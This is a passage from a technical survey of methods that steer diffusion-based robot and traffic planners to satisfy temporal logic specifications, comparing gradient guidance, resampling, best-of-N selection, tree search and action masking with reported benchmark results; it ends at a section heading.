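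The average of several good plans can be a bad plan. If half of the finished plans pass a pillar in the middle of a hall on the left and half pass it on the right, the average plan goes straight through it. This average has negative robustness under the rule "always clear of the pillar", so the guidance pushes the plan sideways to prevent a collision that no finished plan would have contained. The average can also satisfy a rule that the finished plans violate, such as a rule to visit a charger where the pillar stands.

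The Jensen gap is the difference between the average of a function and the function of the average. *A Score-based Generative Solver for PDE-constrained Inverse Problems with Complex Priors* (2024) points out that this gap shrinks to zero as the noise disappears, because an almost clean plan leaves only one possible finished plan. It also states that the gap is zero when the quantity of interest depends linearly on the sample, but a counterexample from Porteous and colleagues shows that this is not true in general.

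In an example from Porteous and colleagues, the samples are points in a plane that form two clusters, one above a line and one below it. The objective favours points near the line, and under the exact reweighting each cluster should receive half of the samples. They ran diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), the standard method built on the one-point estimate, with the exact score function, and it put about 99% of the samples in the cluster nearer the line. According to their analysis, this happens because DPS, with an objective of this kind, behaves as if the strength were higher than the user set it. A planner that uses DPS might therefore return one of two acceptable routes almost every time. A user also cannot rely on a calculated strength of 3.4 to produce exactly 99% satisfaction.

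A high guidance strength can also make the sampler unstable. A program that tries to reach zero on a number line by taking fixed-length steps towards it will overshoot, turn round and overshoot again, forever. Porteous and colleagues show that the usual DPS schedule has this problem near a strict constraint, and that using more and smaller denoising steps does not help, because the guidance step does not shrink with them. Practitioners often switch the guidance off before the last steps, which stops the oscillation but adds a bias of its own. Porteous and colleagues suggest computing each guidance step from the gradient at its end point instead of its starting point. They also explain that an existing variant, STSL, reduces the bias because it adds a second push towards noisy samples whose finished versions are less uncertain.

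### LTLDoG step by step

LTLDoG, from 2024, was the first method to apply this recipe to LTLf. Feng and colleagues first assume that a satisfying plan counts $e \approx 2.7$ times as much as a violating one. In the example above, this would raise the satisfying share only from 10% to 23%. A true-or-false verdict also has no gradient. They therefore replace the verdict with a real-valued evaluator $f$, which works much like STL robustness. In the LTLDoG-S variant, each denoising step goes as follows:

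1. The planner's network reads the noisy plan and estimates the score function. Tweedie's formula turns the result into an estimate of the finished plan.
2. A labelling function gives every proposition a number at every time step, such as the margin by which the robot is inside a region.
3. The evaluator combines these numbers according to the formula, using smooth versions of the minimum and maximum.
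4. The program differentiates the result with respect to the noisy plan. The gradient has to pass back through the evaluator and through the planner's network.
5. The sampler takes its ordinary denoising step and then adds the gradient, multiplied by a step size that plays the role of the strength.

After the last step, the sampler returns the estimate of the finished plan.

The evaluator treats "until" differently from standard robustness. For φ U ψ, it finds the first step at which ψ holds and checks φ only up to there, whereas standard robustness uses the best of all possible steps. Feng and colleagues also treat the factor that normalises the probability of satisfaction as a constant. This keeps the gradient pushing plans toward a larger margin, whereas the gradient of a real probability would fade for plans that satisfy the formula comfortably, because the probability levels off near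 1.

LTLDoG-S needs a differentiable formula for each proposition. The other variant, LTLDoG-R, avoids this during sampling by using a second network. Feng and colleagues train this network to predict the evaluator's value for the finished plan from a noisy plan and an encoding of the LTLf formula. A graph neural network produces the encoding, so the second network can handle new formulas with the same structure as those it trained on. Because it trains with a squared error, the second network learns to predict the average value of the finished plans. Its prediction therefore averages the values of the left-hand and right-hand routes around the pillar, rather than scoring the impossible route through the middle. This is still an approximation, since the average robustness is not the same as the average of its exponential.

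### What LTLDoG achieved

The simplest test, avoidance, required a ball to reach a goal in the large simulated maze from the Maze2d benchmark without entering any of three forbidden blocks. Feng and colleagues ran ten groups of 100 trials. The reward in the last column does not account for violations.

| Method | Planned satisfaction | Executed satisfaction | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 9.5% | 11.0% | 142.2 |
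| SafeDiffuser | 99.4% | 12.3% | 135.8 |
| LTLDoG-S | 99.0% | 73.0% | 97.3 |
| LTLDoG-R | 98.8% | 92.0% | 127.1 |

SafeDiffuser corrects each denoising step to keep the plan out of forbidden areas. Its plans scored best before execution but hardly better than plain Diffuser's when executed. They contained jumps across blocks, whereas LTLDoG's plans went around them. A path can jump from one side of a block to the other without having any point inside it, but a ball that follows this path has to roll through the block.

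The results also depend on the controller that follows the plan. Switching to a controller that checks that the ball has reached each point before sending it to the next raised executed satisfaction to 90.6% for LTLDoG-S and 99.6% for LTLDoG-R, but lowered the reward to 36.2 and 76.4, respectively.

The formula printed in the paper for this task, □¬(p_L ∧ p_M ∧ p_R), forbids only being in all three blocks at once. The blocks do not overlap, so every plan would satisfy it. Diffuser scored 9.5%, so the experiment must have used the intended rule, □(¬p_L ∧ ¬p_M ∧ ¬p_R).

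Rules about order were harder. Feng and colleagues generated 200 nested "until" formulas for the mazes and kept a fifth of them out of the second network's training. In the large maze, LTLDoG-S satisfied 66.6% of these unseen formulas in planning and 24.9% in execution, compared with 57.5% and 39.0% for LTLDoG-R and 11.6% and 11.5% for Diffuser. The executed rate of LTLDoG-R was about eight points lower than on the training formulas. The unseen formulas were probably harder, since LTLDoG-S, which does not train on formulas, dropped by almost as much. LTLDoG-R therefore seems to generalise well to formulas of the same structure.

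Feng and colleagues also guided Diffusion Policy on PushT, the task of pushing a T-shaped block into place. The policy outputs only actions, not states, but in PushT each action is the pusher's next position, so the evaluator can score the actions directly. The original 206 demonstrations had too little variety to contain rule-following behaviour, so the team expanded the set to 6,686 with rotations, reflections and runs of a trained policy. With forbidden regions, both variants raised satisfaction from 34.8% to 85.6%. The final overlap between the block and its target fell from 0.94 to 0.89 for LTLDoG-S and 0.84 for LTLDoG-R.

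With ordering rules, LTLDoG-R did much better than LTLDoG-S. On the training formulas, LTLDoG-R satisfied 69.3%, while LTLDoG-S satisfied 28.2%, barely more than the 22.9% of the unguided policy. On unseen formulas, the rates were 66.0% for LTLDoG-R, 43.0% for LTLDoG-S and 30.7% without guidance. Neither variant solved the whole task, since the average overlap with the target was below 0.4 for every method, including the unguided policy.

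In an ablation in the U-shaped maze, Feng and colleagues trained one guidance network on yes-or-no labels and another on the evaluator's real-valued scores to test whether the size of the margin helps. On the training formulas, executed plans satisfied the specification 40.6% of the time with yes-or-no labels and 51.3% with real-valued scores, compared with 31.0% for Diffuser. Real-valued scores give the network much more to learn from because a yes-or-no label, like an automaton's state, does not show how close a plan came to satisfying the formula.

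In the trials with the four-legged robot, the 24 guided runs in each room repeated only six plans, which Feng and colleagues had selected for feasibility. The trials therefore show mainly that the robot can follow a good plan. The raw plans in simulation are better evidence of how often the method produces a good plan. With temporal formulas, 96.5% of them satisfied the formula in the mock apartment and 66.7% in the office, while none of Diffuser's plans did.

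### Traffic simulation and the cost in realism

Diffusion models had already followed temporal logic rules two years before LTLDoG. *Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation* (Zhong, Rempe and colleagues, 2022) simulates traffic for testing self-driving cars and uses rules written in STL to specify particular behaviour, such as a car stopping at a stop sign.

The CTG model learned from recorded driving in two cities. It denoises the acceleration and turning rate of each car, and a simple vehicle model computes the resulting path, so every path is physically possible. CTG evaluates the rule directly on the partly denoised actions, without a one-point estimate of the finished plan. It can take several gradient steps at each stage of denoising, but limits how far they move the actions. At the end it keeps the best of several samples. For rules such as "no collisions",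 it guides all the cars in a scene together.

Zhong and colleagues measured how large the violations were rather than what share of plans satisfied the specification, so their results are not directly comparable with LTLDoG's. They also measured how far the cars' accelerations and jerks deviated from those of real drivers, and how many cars crashed or left the road. The table compares CTG without guidance to CTG with guidance and selection of the best sample. Lower is better in every column, and the units of violation differ from row to row.

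| Rule | Violation | Deviation from real driving | Cars that crash or leave the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to a speed limit | 1.380 → 0.019 | 0.396 → 0.359 | 30.1% → 16.5% |
| Drive at half the recorded speed | 2.662 → 0.150 | 0.396 → 0.855 | 30.1% → 17.9% |
| Do not collide | 0.172 → 0.040 | 0.396 → 0.569 | 30.1% → 27.1% |
| Stay on the road | 0.369 → 0.341 | 0.396 → 0.501 | 30.1% → 45.5% |
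| Reach a waypoint | 7.052 → 1.943 | 0.396 → 0.564 | 30.1% → 38.7% |

The effect on realism depended on how unusual the requested behaviour was. Most of the recorded cars already kept to the speed limit, and enforcing it made the traffic slightly more realistic. The rule to drive at half the normal speed, which few people do, more than doubled the deviation. In the fourth row, guidance to stay on the road reduced violations of that rule only a little, while the share of cars that crashed or left the road rose by half. The cars presumably avoided the edge of the road by driving into each other, which the rule did not forbid.

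Stronger guidance had diminishing returns. When Zhong and colleagues increased the gradient steps per stage from one to five, the speed violation fell from 0.0189 to 0.0156, but the deviation from real driving rose from 0.359 to 0.456 and the failure rate from 16.5% to 19.7%. Choosing the best of several samples without guidance reduced the violation only from 1.380 to 1.327, while guidance alone reduced it to 0.039 and the two together to 0.019.

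### Searching for a better starting noise

If the sampler adds no fresh noise during denoising, the starting noise $z$ determines the whole plan $G(z)$. A program can then search for a $z$ that leads to a satisfying plan, without changing the denoising steps. The search scores the finished plan, so it needs no one-point estimate. However, every step of a gradient search has to run the full denoising process and differentiate through all of it.

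STRELGen, by Bonin, Giacomarra and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Neuro-Symbolic Scenario Generation with Spatio-Temporal Logic*, searches in this way for dangerous traffic scenes, again to test self-driving cars. Its formulas come from a relative of STL with added operators for spatial relations between road users, such as "a fast vehicle comes within the safety distance of a cyclist". The search climbs the gradient of

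$$J(z) = \rho(G(z)) - \frac{c}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2,$$

where the second term penalises starting noise that the model would rarely draw, and $c$ sets the size of the penalty. If the search fails, it starts again from new noise.

The share of scenes that satisfied the formula rose from 13.6% to 100%. Since the program restarts until it finds a satisfying scene, the 100% is only weak evidence of how reliable a single search is. Bonin and colleagues also counted potential collisions, in which a vehicle comes within 0.9 metres of another road user. In 30 scenes per formula, these rose from 0 to 5 for vehicles near pedestrians or cyclists, from 5 to 19 for fast vehicles behind slow ones, and from 0 to 7 for a fast car among slow ones. They tried each formula on only one traffic situation and judged the scenes' realism by eye, whereas Zhong and colleagues had measured it.

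The penalty on $z$ is also a crude guard against unrealistic scenes. It keeps the search from making $z$ too long, but it also pulls $z$ toward lengths that are too short, because the penalty is smallest when every entry is zero. A random noise vector with 1,000 entries nearly always has a length close to 32, the square root of 1,000, and the model was trained on vectors of about that length.

Paiola, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Task Convergent Flow Matching for Generative Robotics*, address this by keeping the length of the starting noise within its usual range. They use no temporal logic, but their requirement that the task error stay below a given curve throughout each stretch of motion has the same form as an "always" formula. Contact between objects makes gradients unreliable, so their program tries many starting noises in a physics simulator and concentrates the search around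 the best ones. It raised success on PushT from 31.3% to 88.5%. When the search could choose any starting noise, 34.1% of the executed stretches of motion fell outside the distribution of the demonstrations. Restricting the length reduced this to 11.3%, about the same as for demonstrations the model had not trained on, so most of the loss of realism was avoidable in this case.

### Checking, resampling and learned predictions

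Guided samplers still produce many plans that violate the formula. Eappen, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report in *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* that earlier methods of this kind succeed only 50% to 80% of the time. Their planner, DIFF-MA, draws eight candidates at once and keeps the one with the highest exact robustness. If a single plan satisfies the formula half the time, at least one of eight independent plans does so 99.6% of the time. DIFF-MA repeats the draw up to 40 times, stopping once the best plan's exact robustness exceeds a small positive threshold. This check also catches violating plans that a smooth score would pass, an error that Damera and colleagues demonstrated. If every attempt fails, DIFF-MA returns the best plan it found, which may violate the formula.

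DIFF-MA plans for many robots at once, each with its own STL formula, although its diffusion model was trained only on single robots. Its guidance uses the gradient of the robustness. It also simulates the robots' controller to measure how far they would stray from the plan, including when they swerve to avoid each other, and pushes the plan towards one they can follow. Because this simulation is slow, DIFF-MA includes it only in about the last fifth of the denoising steps, when the plan has taken shape.

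Eappen and colleagues compared DIFF-MA with an extension of LTLDoG that also resamples but plans for each robot separately. With 32 simulated robots, DIFF-MA satisfied the formulas without a collision in at least 84% of runs for every type of task, while the LTLDoG extension averaged less than 79%. Most of the difference came from collisions, which occurred in 10.9% of DIFF-MA's runs and 27.5% of the extension's. Reducing the weight of the simulated controller a thousandfold lowered DIFF-MA's success by only about 2%, though the robots then took 17% longer to finish. With 128 robots on a larger map, only 42% of DIFF-MA's runs were safe, because the controller could no longer keep the robots apart. The check before execution certifies only the plan, so it cannot prevent these collisions.

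All these methods rely on the robustness changing smoothly as the plan improves. This works for distances and speeds, but less well for a proposition such as "the drawer is open", whose score may not change until the gripper has hold of the handle. Zoellner and Manganaris (2026), in *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*, train a second network on the same demonstrations as the policy to predict which outcomes are likely after a proposed sequence of actions. The predicted probability that the drawer will open can rise gradually as the actions improve, so it can guide the sampling where a hand-written score cannot. Neither network is trained on formulas, and together they can carry out sequences of behaviours that no single demonstration contains. Zoellner and Manganaris tested the method in simulated navigation and manipulation and on a real robot, where it did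 substantially better than earlier temporal logic methods. For rules with a useful margin, such as keeping a distance, they add a controller that adjusts the chosen actions using ordinary robustness.

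## Using a separate world model to judge proposed actions

Zoellner and colleagues apply a formula to an action-only policy, such as Diffusion Policy, by adding a separate world model trained on the same data as the policy. The world model predicts the states that the proposed actions would lead to, and a program computes the formula's robustness on those states.

### Passing the gradient back through the rollout

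Let the policy propose the actions $a_0, \ldots, a_{H-1}$ from the current state $\hat s_0$. The world model $f$ predicts one state after another, and the robustness of the predicted states becomes the objective $J$:

$$\hat s_{i+1} = f(\hat s_i, a_i), \qquad J = \rho(\hat s_1, \ldots, \hat s_H).$$

An action affects the next state directly and all later states indirectly. The chain rule adds up these effects:

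$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial a_j} = \sum_{i=j+1}^{H} \frac{\partial \rho}{\partial \hat s_i}\,\frac{\partial \hat s_i}{\partial \hat s_{i-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial \hat s_{j+2}}{\partial \hat s_{j+1}}\,\frac{\partial \hat s_{j+1}}{\partial a_j}.$$

For example, suppose each action adds its value to the tilt of a can, which starts upright. The actions +2, +4 and −1 then give tilts of 2, 6 and 5 degrees. Under the rule "always less than 5 degrees", the robustness is 5 − 6 = −1, and it depends only on the second tilt. Its derivative is −1 for each of the first two actions and 0 for the third. Lowering the first two actions by 0.6 each changes the tilts to 1.4, 4.8 and 3.8, and the robustness rises to 0.2.

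In this example, all the factors between states equal 1. If they were all 1.1, the gradient would grow about fourfold over 15 steps, and if they were 0.9, it would shrink to about a fifth. Long rollouts can therefore make the gradient explode or vanish even when the predictions are accurate.

Zoellner and colleagues add the gradient to every denoising step:

$$\mathbf a^{k-1} = \mu_\theta(\mathbf a^k, \hat s_0, k) + \lambda\,\nabla_{\mathbf a^k} J(\mathbf a^k) + \sigma^k \epsilon.$$

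The first term is the policy's own denoising step, and the last is fresh noise. The middle term is soft guidance as before, but uses predicted states instead of planned ones. The world model rolls out the noisy actions themselves, not an estimate of the finished ones, so a model trained only on clean actions may predict their effects badly. *DynaGuide* (Du and Song, 2025) had already guided an action-only policy through a dynamics model, using pictures of wanted and unwanted outcomes instead of temporal logic formulas. Du and Song added noise to the actions when training the dynamics model so that it could handle noisy actions during guidance.

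After the last denoising step, Zoellner and colleagues take a few more steps up the gradient, which in its simplest form means repeating

$$\mathbf a^0 \leftarrow \mathbf a^0 + \eta\,\nabla_{\mathbf a^0} J(\mathbf a^0)$$

with a step size $\eta$. They found that this improves satisfaction. The actions are clean by now, so the predictions should be at their most reliable, but no further denoising pulls the actions back towards the demonstrations. Too many of these steps could end up exploiting the world model's errors.

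### The Can Transport test

Zoellner and colleagues tested the method on Can Transport, a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up a can and drops it into a box. The policy had learned from varied human demonstrations and often tilted the can. The specification was $\square(R_{zz} > \cos 5^\circ)$, where $R_{zz}$ is the cosine of the can's tilt. The sample-and-rank baseline draws several action sequences and executes the one with the highest predicted robustness. They ran each method 50 times.

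| Method | Average tilt | Runs that violated the formula | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 8.51° | 84% | 100% |
| Sample-and-rank | 8.42° | 82% | 98% |
| Gradient guidance | 1.93° | 4% | 100% |

Guidance reduced the number of runs with violations from 42 to 2. With only 50 runs, the true violation rate with guidance could be from about 1% to 13%, but the improvement is far too large to be due to chance. There is no result without the final ascent steps, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the improvement.

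This formula needs a high guidance strength, because a perfectly upright can has a robustness of only $1 - \cos 5^\circ \approx 0.004$. $\lambda$ has to be about 420 for the factor $e^{\lambda\rho}$ to be 100 times larger for an upright can than for one tilted by 8.5 degrees.

The test covers one task and one "always" formula over a short horizon, which is the easiest case for this method. If the can stays upright during every stretch of motion between replans, it stays upright for the whole run. The rule "never enter the kitchen until you have been cleaned" cannot be checked one stretch at a time in this way. A short rollout from the far end of the hall may not reach the cleaning station, and a rollout that starts after the cleaning contains no record of it unless the state includes one. Zoellner and colleagues propose a world model that predicts the automaton's next state, but they have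 not built it.

Results on other tasks also suggest that guidance through a world model will often help less. *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (An, Jia and colleagues, 2026) guided policies towards states resembling expert demonstrations, under conditions that differed from training. Across seven simulated tasks, ordinary guidance raised average success only from 40% to 43% and lowered success on two of the tasks. Average success rose to 52% when the program used the observed results of earlier actions to correct the world model's predictions and gave more weight to the features that the robot's actions affect.

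### Choosing among finished candidates

Sample-and-rank is a form of best-of-N sampling. It comes from generative predictive control (GPC), by Qi, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Enhancement of Generative Robot Policies via Predictive World Modeling*. With robustness as the reward, it draws $N$ action sequences $\mathbf a^{(1)}, \ldots, \mathbf a^{(N)}$ and executes

$$\mathbf a^{(n^*)}, \qquad n^* = \arg\max_n J(\mathbf a^{(n)}).$$

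If each independent draw satisfies the formula with probability $p$, at least one of $N$ draws does so with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. The unguided policy satisfied the formula in 16% of runs, so at least one of ten independent runs would satisfy it 83% of the time, but sample-and-rank satisfied it in only 18% of runs.

This is even more surprising because sample-and-rank chooses again at every replan. Suppose a run had 20 independent decisions, each with the same chance of keeping the can upright. That chance would have to be about 91% for 16% of runs to satisfy the specification. Choosing the better of two candidates at each decision would then raise the satisfaction rate to 86%.

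Zoellner and colleagues do not give the number of candidates. They suggest that gradients may recover behaviours that the policy rarely produces. The most likely explanation, though this is an inference, is that the candidates at any one moment were too similar. From the same starting state, the policy can carry the can in several ways, but the grip may largely determine which one it uses. Before the grip, a short rollout may end too early to show any tilt, so all the candidates score about the same. After the grip, they may all tilt the can. An inaccurate world model is a less likely explanation, since the gradient method used the same kind of predictions and worked.

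Experiments on other robot policies support this explanation. Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, studied models that output actions together with predictions of their results. After 16 steps, candidates from the same state typically put the robot's hand within 0.15 to 0.35 centimetres of each other. Du and Song note that when the robot is close to an object, its policy may propose only one behaviour, so selection has no alternative to choose. In their simulated tasks with movable cubes, gradient guidance through the dynamics model did better than the unguided policy, but selection with the same model did not. When they kept only 1% of the training examples of turning on a switch, guidance still produced that behaviour 40% of the time.

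Even the apparent benefit of choosing with hindsight can be mostly luck. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried 16 candidates from each of 48 simulated states. Always picking a candidate that turned out to succeed would have raised success from 68.9% to 79.2%, but the choice could affect the outcome in only six states, where some candidates succeeded and others failed. Gao and colleagues found a similar gain of 12.3 points in their own experiment, then repeated each candidate with fresh randomness in everything that followed. A selector that had already seen three outcomes per candidate kept only about 9% of the gain.

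Candidates can be made more varied, but this has risks. Gao and colleagues shifted the proposed actions by 2 to 10 centimetres, which created room for improvements of up to 16 points. *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) instead raises the sampling temperature, which makes unusual actions more likely. The best candidate stood out clearly only at temperatures that were unsafe on the real robot. At a safer temperature, choosing among eight candidates improved an early version of the policy but made two later versions worse.

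Selection can still beat gradients when candidates are cheap. Qi and colleagues compared the two on pushing a T-shaped block, scored by its overlap with the target. With a small world model that predicts positions directly, choosing among 1,000 candidates scored 0.932. Refining a single candidate with 30 gradient steps scored 0.886, and the policy alone scored 0.812. With a slower model that predicts images, the order was reversed:

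| Method | Score | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.642 | 0.5 s |
| Best of 100 candidates | 0.739 | 12 s |
| One candidate, 25 gradient steps | 0.791 | 39 s |
| Ten candidates, 25 gradient steps each | 0.882 | 374 s |

Unlike Zoellner and colleagues, Qi and colleagues apply gradients only to finished actions. Their image model generates its predictions from random noise, and they had to keep this noise fixed because the gradient steps failed when it changed between predictions. Adding random exploration to the world model's training data improved performance by about 10%. Such data could matter for the can test too, because a world model trained only on demonstrations has seen few of the actions that guidance might propose.

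### Resampling unfinished plans

Best-of-N fully denoises even hopeless candidates. *Sequential Monte Carlo* instead denoises a population of plans together and shifts its effort towards the promising ones. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, describe the general method. For a temporal formula, it would work as follows:

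1. The sampler partly denoises each plan in the population and estimates what the finished plan will look like.
2. It computes the robustness of each estimate, using a world model if the plan contains only actions.
3. It draws a new population from the old one, in which high-scoring plans tend to appear several times and low-scoring ones tend to disappear.
4. It continues denoising with fresh noise, so that copies of the same plan can develop differently, and repeats the process.

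The weights at successive checks must multiply to $e^{\lambda\rho}$ for the finished plan. One way to do this is to weight each plan by $e^{\lambda(\rho_{\text{new}}-\rho_{\text{old}})}$ at every check, where $\rho_{\text{old}}$ is the value from the previous check, or zero at the first. With enough plans, the results follow the same reweighted distribution that soft guidance is meant to sample from, without any gradients.

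Resampling can find outputs that independent draws rarely contain. Singhal and colleagues tested this by steering a text generator towards toxic language, which can help test safety filters. Only 0.3% of ordinary samples were toxic, so eight independent draws would include a toxic one about 2.4% of the time. Resampling a population of eight raised the toxicity rate to 64.7%.

Resampling can discard a good plan because an early estimate was wrong, and it cannot recover that plan later. In *MOSAIC* (Bodmer, Rickenbach and colleagues, 2026), resampling solved 90.9% of simulated navigation problems with new obstacles, but only 55.7% of the solutions were distinct.

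A robot that replans at every step can also lose a good route by starting from scratch each time. Simsir, Fardinfar and Oguz (2026), in *P3*, calculate that a route with a 1% chance per draw takes 69 independent draws to find with even odds. Their method keeps the whole population of plans. After each action, it moves every plan forward by one step, partly covers it with noise and denoises it again. In a simulated corridor with four forbidden regions, the share of runs that reached the goal without a violation was:

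| Method | New plans at every step | Plans kept between steps |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 34% | 87% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 48% | 99% |

Keeping the plans helped more than resampling did, but the full method still completed only 21% of runs cleanly in a maze where the only permitted route was a long detour. Too much noise erases the route that the method is meant to keep. Simsir and colleagues tested only fixed regions and boundaries. For an "until" formula, the program would also have to carry the automaton's state forward, because moving the plan on by one step removes the part that has already happened.

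### Searching a tree of choices

Tree search builds plans piece by piece, and many plans can share the same beginning. With four skills to choose from at each of six stages, there are 4,096 possible sequences. If a first skill breaks an "always" rule, the search can discard all 1,024 sequences that start with it at once.

*A Value Function Space Approach for Hierarchical Planning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2024) applies this idea to learned robot skills. A learned model predicts the outcome of each skill, and Monte Carlo tree search looks for the sequence with the highest robustness. At each branch, the search chooses the option with the largest value of

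$$\frac{\text{total score}}{n} + \frac{c\sqrt{n_{\text{parent}}}}{n},$$

where $n$ counts earlier visits to that option and $n_{\text{parent}}$ counts visits to the branch above it. The first term favours options that have scored well on average, and the second favours ones that the search has rarely tried. The robot executes the first skill and searches again. Tree search is also a common choice when the dynamics are uncertain, a setting in which *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) plans to maximise the probability of satisfying an LTL formula.

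A diffusion planner generates all the steps of a plan together, so a tree search has no obvious places to branch. *Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning* (2025) divides the plan into subplans and branches on how strongly to guide each one. It estimates where a branch might lead by quickly and roughly denoising the rest of the plan. *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search* (2025) instead branches on the random noise added at each denoising step, but the computation needed for full tree search then grows with the square of the number of steps.

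### When selection is preferable

Selection needs only a score or a verdict, so it can use a collision checker, a physics simulator or an automaton even when these don't provide the useful gradient that guidance needs. For example, it can rank plans by how far they get through the automaton. Qi and colleagues had a vision-language model choose among ten candidates by looking at pictures of their predicted outcomes. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025) gives passing through a particular state as an example of a requirement that simple gradient guidance cannot handle.

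The other reason is to stay close to what the policy would do anyway. Best-of-N returns one of the policy's own samples unchanged and makes any given plan at most $N$ times as likely as before. Gradient guidance has no such limit, so it can push a plan outside the range of the training data and break rules that the policy learned but the formula omits.

Bodmer and colleagues demonstrated this with mazes whose walls the planner knew only from training, while the guidance objective covered only newly added obstacles. Gradient guidance increased wall collisions from 38.8% to 50.3% and reduced success from 13.8% to 4.4%. Resampling reduced wall collisions to 7.6%. Their method, MOSAIC, searches over all the random noise used in denoising and scores only finished plans. It searches separately around each type of route, to avoid averaging a left-hand route with a right-hand one, and penalises plans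 that look unlike the training data. It solved 80.7% of the problems with 3.9% wall collisions, and 99.5% of its solutions were distinct. Without the penalty, wall collisions rose to 23.2%, so even a method without gradients can drift from what the planner learned. MOSAIC takes about twice as long as comparable sampling methods.

Staying close to the policy also limits what selection can achieve. *DREAM-Chunk* (2026) uses a world model to switch between sampled action sequences during execution, but it can select only recoveries that the policy already proposes. A practical compromise is to guide several candidates and keep the one with the highest exact robustness, much as DIFF-MA does. For an action-only policy, however, computing that robustness still relies on the states that the world model predicts.

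## Hard constraints on discrete action choices

When a policy picks each action from a short list, a program can rule out violations by *masking*. Before each choice, the program predicts where every action would lead, gives zero probability to those that would break the formula, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Suppose a robot stands at the kitchen door and has not been cleaned. Its policy gives "forward" a probability of 0.6, "turn left" 0.3 and "turn right" 0.1. Masking removes "forward" and raises "turn left" to 0.75 and "turn right" to 0.25. In practice, the program sets the network's raw score for the forbidden action, its *logit*, to minus infinity before the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

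Masking comes from language models, where developers use it to force output into an exact format, such as JSON, that other software can read. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes it as widely deployed in commercial systems. A program can check a format rule by reading the text. Checking a rule about a kitchen also requires a model of how each action changes the state, because the rule concerns the robot's position.

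### SafeDec

SafeDec (Kapoor et al., ICML 2026) applies masking to robot navigation. For each available action, it computes the robot's next position with a simple motion model, adds that position to the path so far, and evaluates the STL formula on the result. The hard version masks every action whose predicted path violates the formula.

The other version reweights the actions by robustness instead. If an action has logit $z_i$ and its predicted path has robustness $r_i$, the new logit is

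$$\tilde z_i = z_i + \beta e^{\alpha r_i},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 10$, for example, an action with a margin of 0.1 gains a factor of about 7.4 over an action that violates the rule by 0.1. If the policy prefers the violating action by more than that, the robot will probably still take it. Kapoor and colleagues accept this because the motion model is only approximate, and an action that looks slightly unsafe may turn out to be safe.

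For an "always" rule, the robustness is the smallest margin on the path so far. Once the robot has passed within five centimetres of a forbidden region, all later actions that keep it farther away than that get the same score. The reweighting then favours keeping away from the region only when the robot is about to come closer than it did before.

Kapoor and colleagues tested both versions on three navigation policies in simulated homes, with tasks such as finding a named object. SPOC learned by imitating shortest paths, PoliFormer learned by reinforcement learning, and FLaRe is a version of SPOC fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. They placed the regions at random and gave the checker their exact coordinates. For comparison, they tried filtering, which replaces the policy's chosen action with a default one, such as turning in place, if the choice violates the rule. The table gives the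 percentage of runs that satisfied the rule, followed by the percentage that completed the task, averaged over the three policies.

| Rule | No constraint | Filtering | Masking | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid forbidden regions | 74.8 / 82.3 | 100 / 75.3 | 100 / 77.3 | 87.8 / 80.7 |
| Avoid region 2 until region 1 is reached | 73.0 / 80.7 | 100 / 68.8 | 100 / 72.0 | 91.7 / 77.5 |
| Never re-enter a region after leaving it | 82.7 / 79.8 | 100 / 69.7 | 100 / 72.3 | 95.3 / 77.2 |
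| Stay inside the allowed regions | 73.0 / 81.3 | 100 / 68.7 | 100 / 72.2 | 87.0 / 76.3 |

Without a constraint, 16% to 32% of runs violated the rule, depending on the policy and the rule. Masking removed all of these violations, while 4% to 20% of runs still violated the rule under reweighting. Masking completed more tasks than filtering in all twelve combinations of policy and rule, by 0.5 to 5 percentage points, presumably because it falls back on the policy's next most probable actions. The drop in task success from masking varied a lot. Under the avoidance rule, it was 10 points for SPOC, 4 for PoliFormer and 1 for FLaRe, but FLaRe lost 13.5 points when it had to stay inside the allowed regions.

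These figures overstate the loss from masking, because the success rate without a constraint includes runs that broke the rule. Under the ordering rule, between 54% and 73% of unconstrained runs completed the task and satisfied the rule, compared with 72% of masked runs. If only successes that follow the rule count, masking lowers the success rate by at most about one percentage point on average, and may raise it by as much as about 18.

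The best reweighting strength, $\beta$, depends on the policy. For PoliFormer, raising $\beta$ to 10 improved both specification satisfaction and task success, and only higher values reduced success. For FLaRe, task success fell as satisfaction rose.

Kapoor and colleagues also added masking to SafeVLA, a policy trained with penalties for unsafe behaviour around fragile and dangerous objects. The benchmark's safety cost fell from 0.205 to 0.015, and task success fell from 86.5% to 82.0%. Masking can thus make a policy safer even after safety training. When masking was added to FLaRe on the same benchmark, the safety cost fell only from 0.192 to 0.115. Either the formulas didn't cover everything the benchmark penalises, or the motion model failed to predict some violations.

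### Dead ends

SafeDec predicts only one step ahead, which is enough for these four rules. Each rule is broken when the robot moves to a place where it must not be, so checking the next position catches the violation just before it happens. The robot also always has a permitted action, because it can turn in place without changing its position. A car at speed cannot do this, and its next position may still be clear of a wall when it is already too late to brake, so even "always avoid the wall" requires a longer prediction.

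The rule "reach a charger within 60 steps" can become impossible to satisfy long before it is violated. Suppose 30 steps have passed and the shortest route to the charger takes exactly 30 more. If the robot now uses even one step for something else, such as looking around, it will need at least 30 steps and have only 29 left. It has then reached a *dead end*, a state from which no continuation satisfies the formula. Its path so far hasn't broken the rule, so a one-step check would keep allowing every action for the next 28 steps, then reject all of them on the last one.

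### Testing each action with a backup policy

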